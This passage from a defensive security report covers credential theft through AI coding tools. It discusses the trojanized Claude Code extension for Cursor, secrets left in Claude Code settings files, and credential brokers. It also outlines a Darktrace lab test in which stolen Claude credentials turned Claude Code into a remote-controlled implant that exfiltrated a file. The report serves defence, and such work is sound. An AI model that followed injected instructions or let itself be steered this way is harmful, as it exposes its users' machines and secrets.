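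An attacker can also use one credential to get another with more access. The attacker who breached Cursor started with a read-only key held by a supplier. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* adds that the attacker obtained credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support staff. Those credentials could give access to accounts unrelated to Cursor.

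### Secrets in project files and session records

Some credentials leak without malware, because an agent writes them into a file that a developer later publishes. In Claude Code, a developer can approve a shell command and choose not to be asked again. Claude Code then saves the exact command, including any password or token in it, in a settings file in the project folder.

According to GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*, Claude Code keeps this file out of Git through the developer's personal Git settings, which are not shared with the repository. In early November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported 104,185 copies of the file in public repositories. Of these, 1,122 (about one in 93) held at least one secret. Hundreds more secrets remained only in the repositories' history after someone had deleted the file.

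Apiiro counted only one type of file from one product, in public repositories. Secrets in those files may also have expired, so the figure is a poor estimate of how many working keys agents have exposed. The count leaves out MCP settings, which can leak in the same way because developers often put a server's key in the file used to start the server.

Malware can collect more, as the Nx packages did, but it has to run on each victim's machine, whereas anyone can search public repositories.

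Session records are a less obvious place for secrets. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that, according to Cursor, the attacker copied records from fewer than 0.05% of users, and the exposed API credentials affected fewer than 0.01% of customers. That was enough to get the attacker into Cursor's internal services. AI chats from Notion, a note-taking service that used the same supplier, also leaked. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that the chats kept everything users had typed, including any passwords or keys they had pasted in.

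GitLab recommends an ignore rule in every repository, a server rule that rejects the file by name, and a scan of what developers push. The server rule checks only newly added files, so someone has to remove existing copies first. None of this helps once a secret is public. Deleting the record does not cancel the token, so the owner has to replace it at the service that issued it.

### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

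#### Short-lived and narrow tokens

The service that issues a token can set an expiry time and a list of permitted actions, and refuse any request outside them. Expiry works best against old copies of a token. Cursor's stolen records dated mostly from 2025, yet some of the credentials in them still worked in 2026. If those credentials had expired after a day, the attacker could not have used them.

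Expiry also helps when a warning comes late. David (2026) writes in *Fireworks AI Breach* that Fireworks found unauthorised use of its internal credentials on 6 October. UA.News reports that Fireworks told Notion on the evening of 2 November, 27 days later. A customer would not know to replace a stolen key before such a warning, but a key with a one-week lifetime would have stopped working in the meantime.

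A credential's scope matters more when a thief acts within hours. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) reports a lab test by the security company Darktrace. The researchers took a user's Claude credentials from a machine they had already compromised, then used a storage feature of Anthropic's platform to send jobs to Claude Code on that machine and the platform's file service to extract a 1 GB file. A standard API key gives access to that storage feature, but OAuth credentials do not. Tim Bazalgette, Darktrace's chief AI officer, recommends OAuth where a platform allows it, and otherwise short-lived, narrowly scoped keys. Darktrace tested one platform and has not seen criminals use the technique.

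SSH access can work in a similar way. Teleport's *Configuring Break-Glass SSH Access for Disaster Recovery* describes servers that accept short-lived certificates issued by a central authority instead of permanent keys. It warns that anyone who can access the certificates on a machine can use them.

During a session, a malicious tool can use any short-lived token to do whatever the token permits until it expires. If the tool keeps running, it can copy each replacement token or use the developer's saved login to request new ones.

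#### Keys held in hardware

A USB security key, or a security chip in the computer, can create a private key and never release it. When a server sends a challenge to verify identity, the computer passes it to the device, which returns only a signature. A malicious tool that searches the SSH folder finds nothing it can use on another machine.

The tool can still request a signature from the device while the device is connected. Many devices can require a touch for each signature, which blocks silent requests. But the touch does not show which program made the request, so the developer may approve a malicious one that arrives just as they push code. Some SSH set-ups also reuse an open connection, which the tool could then use without another touch.

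Hardware protects only credentials that work by signing. It doesn't protect an ordinary API key, which a program has to send in full with each request, or the cookie a website issues after a hardware-protected login.

#### Vaults that ask before release

A vault, such as a password manager with a command-line program, encrypts its secrets and releases one only when the developer approves with a fingerprint or password. A malicious tool that searches the disk for plaintext keys then finds fewer.

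After the developer approves a request, the vault passes the secret to the program that needs it, often as an environment variable. A malicious package imported by the project's tests may inherit that variable. Some vaults also remember an approval for a while to spare the developer further prompts, and a malicious tool may be able to make its own requests during that time.

Vault prompts also depend on the developer's attention, but they may cause less approval fatigue than an agent's prompts because they appear less often.

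#### Separate accounts for production

Thoughtworks advises companies to keep permissions for production, the live systems that customers use, separate from those for everyday development. A developer then writes code under one account and logs in to another for the rare jobs that touch live data, so a malicious tool on the coding machine finds only the first account's credentials.

A malicious tool without production credentials can still change the source code, and the company's build system may later deploy that code with its own production rights. A second person therefore needs to review changes before they go live. If the developer logs in to production from the same machine, the tool may also be able to use that session.

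Companies also have to decide which systems count as production. According to Network Security Magazine, Cursor says the attack did not affect its production environment. But the attacker could write to the marketplace's cache and use it to deliver code to developers. Any system that delivers software to other people needs the same protection as customer data.

#### Credential brokers

A broker keeps the credential away from the agent altogether. It is a program outside the agent's sandbox that handles requests in four steps:

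1. The agent sends its request to the broker without the real key.
2. The broker compares the destination and the action with its rules.
3. If the rules allow the request, the broker adds the key and sends it on.
4. The broker passes the response back to the agent, after removing the key if the response repeats it.

With a credential broker, the key never enters the agent's context, environment or files, so neither an injected instruction nor a malicious package in the sandbox can copy it. Claude Code once sent its API key to whatever address a malicious project specified. A broker that attached the key only to requests for Anthropic's own address would have kept it from the attacker.

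A malicious tool can still make any request that the broker allows. It cannot steal a GitHub token, but it may be able to use one to delete a branch. The broker's rules therefore have to cover actions as well as addresses. In Darktrace's test, the commands and the stolen file travelled through the same address that Claude Code uses for ordinary model requests. A broker that allowed model requests but refused file uploads could have stopped the file from being sent that way.

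The broker must also run where the malicious tool cannot read its memory or files. A local MCP server running unsandboxed under the same account as the broker could probably get the key from it.

### Detecting a compromise on a developer machine

These protections reduce what a thief gains, but someone still has to notice the theft. Thoughtworks recommends alerts for four kinds of event, and the tampered Claude Code extension caused three of them.

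| Event | What the October extension did | Ordinary work that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| New SSH key | Added the attacker's key to those that can log in to the account | Setting up a new laptop or server |
| New startup item | Added a file with an Apple-style name on Macs, and tried to add a task called SysMon on Windows | Installing a database or container program |
| Unusual read of credential files | Sent only the names of environment variables | Running a cloud or Git command |
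| Tunnel to an unfamiliar address | Opened an SSH connection to the attacker's server | Remote development, or showing a test website to a client |

The tunnel can get past most firewalls because they block strangers from connecting in but let a laptop connect out. A login through the tunnel appears to come from the machine itself, so Phorion suggests searching the SSH logs for local logins that used the attacker's key, according to Help Net Security.

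The last column of the table shows why such alerts produce many false alarms. If a company has 500 developers who each trigger one false alarm a week, and an analyst needs ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them takes about 83 hours a week, or two full-time jobs. The extension used two public websites to look up the machine's internet address, and Cursor notes in its list of warning signs that contact with those sites alone is not evidence of infection.

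Knowing which process caused an event helps to sort these alerts. Developers often add SSH keys, but an editor extension has little reason to. Coding agents make this signal less reliable, because an agent asked to set up a server may legitimately add a key from inside the editor. The attack in Darktrace's test is even harder to spot on the network, because all the attacker's traffic went to Anthropic's address once the agent was running.

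The agent's own records can fill part of the gap. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how the software company Elastic collects them from its engineers' machines. Claude Code can report each tool call, whether it succeeded, and whether a person or an automatic rule approved it. This reporting is off by default, and it leaves out prompts and tool arguments unless an administrator turns them on. The records help trace what an agent did after an injected instruction, but they would not have captured the October extension's code, which ran without the agent.

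#### Repository and cloud logs

Malware on a laptop can delete local logs, but it cannot easily change the ones that GitHub or a cloud provider keeps. The provider's logs also record what a thief does with a stolen credential on another computer. Thoughtworks suggests matching local logs with the provider's. An odd process on a laptop becomes urgent if the same developer's account then logs in from an unfamiliar place, copies many repositories at once or changes a deployment pipeline.

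Alerts can fail when the thief's activity looks legitimate. Uber traces the theft of driver's licence data to the same supplier breach that affected Cursor. The attacker used the supplier's valid credentials, and Uber's alerts never fired, according to David. He recommends that companies accept each supplier's key only from the networks it should come from. They would then refuse a thief who used the key from elsewhere, and the refused attempt would be a warning that the key may have been stolen.

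Alerts on credentials that nobody should normally use produce far fewer false alarms. Teleport says any use of its emergency account should lead to an immediate investigation. A company can do something similar by planting a fake key on developers' machines and watching for attempts to use it.

### Why removing the October extension was not enough

The tampered extension added an SSH key and startup items outside its own folder and started a tunnel process that kept running after the editor closed. Uninstalling an extension deletes only its folder, so it would not have removed the key or startup items, or stopped the tunnel.

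Updating to version 2.1.314 replaced the malicious release, but *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* notes that the update left any existing backdoor in place. Taking the attacker's server offline did not clean the machines either. In May, Nx Console's users were similarly advised to update, remove whatever the malware had left behind, and replace every credential it could have reached.

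### The order of recovery

Cursor published its instructions on 29 October, the day of the attack. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) followed a day later with an analysis and its own guidance. Cursor first has users check for the attacker's key, which carries a recognisable label. That check works only for this attack, because another attacker would use another label. On an affected machine, recovery then goes as follows:

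1. **Isolate the machine.** Disconnecting it cuts any tunnel and stops the malware from sending more data. Thoughtworks also tells companies to practise preserving evidence. It makes sense to copy the SSH logs at this point, because they may show whether the attacker logged in.
2. **Remove what the add-on left behind.** Cursor's clean-up scripts for macOS and Windows delete the extension, its startup items, the tunnel processes and the SSH key, and report an error if anything remains. After other attacks, this step should include the agent's settings. *Active Malware Campaign Targets Claude Code Users via Compromised npm Packages* describes malware that put its backdoor in Claude Code's configuration files.
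3. **Replace credentials from a clean device.** Malware on the affected machine could copy the new credentials as the developer creates them. Cursor advises replacing every credential and login session that the machine could reach, because the attacker might have read them later through the backdoor.
4. **Review repositories and cloud accounts.** A thief may have used a credential before the owner replaced it. The review should look for code changes, package releases, cloud users and access keys that nobody on the team recognises.
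5. **Rebuild if in doubt.** Cursor tells users to assess whether they should rebuild the machine, which means erasing it and reinstalling everything. Mynavi News reports that Cursor recommends a rebuild when the scripts fail or the user cannot confirm that the machine is safe.

Cursor lists removing the malicious tool before replacing credentials, but a developer with a second, clean device can cancel the most powerful credentials immediately and leave the rest until the first machine is clean. TeamPCP's victims had only hours before someone used their credentials. Long-lived cloud and publishing keys are good candidates to cancel first, and so are any environment variables whose names look like secrets, because the attacker received a list of those variables.

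#### Where rotation falls short

Replacing a credential helps only if the old one stops working. Linux Journal's *SSH Key Rotation with the POSIX Shell* points out that a new SSH key achieves little while servers still accept the old one, so someone has to remove the old key from every server. Changing a password also may not end sessions that are already open.

Rotation can also miss a credential. In TecnoAndroid's account, Cursor noticed unusual activity, revoked the supplier's key, replaced the exposed credentials and shut down some internal services. But the attacker already held another credential that could publish to the extension marketplace, and used it on 29 October. An inventory of each system's credentials, made before any attack, makes missing one less likely.

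Knostic's *Revoking your token won't save you* describes malicious VS Code extensions that abuse the editor's shared GitHub login to gain access to the developer's repositories. The attacker keeps this access even after the developer uninstalls the extension, revokes the token and changes the password. The developer therefore also has to check the account's settings for access the attacker has added, including SSH keys, authorised applications and collaborators.

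#### When to rebuild

A clean-up script can find only what it was written to look for. It suits a machine where the extension ran but the attacker never logged in, which Cursor thinks was the usual case in October. If the logs are missing or contain a login through the tunnel, the attacker could have installed anything, so rebuilding the machine is safer.

Restoring the whole home folder from a recent backup can also bring the malware back after a rebuild, because startup items, accepted SSH keys and agent settings may be stored there. It is safer to fetch source code again from the reviewed repositories, reinstall tools from their publishers, and copy back only the documents the developer needs.
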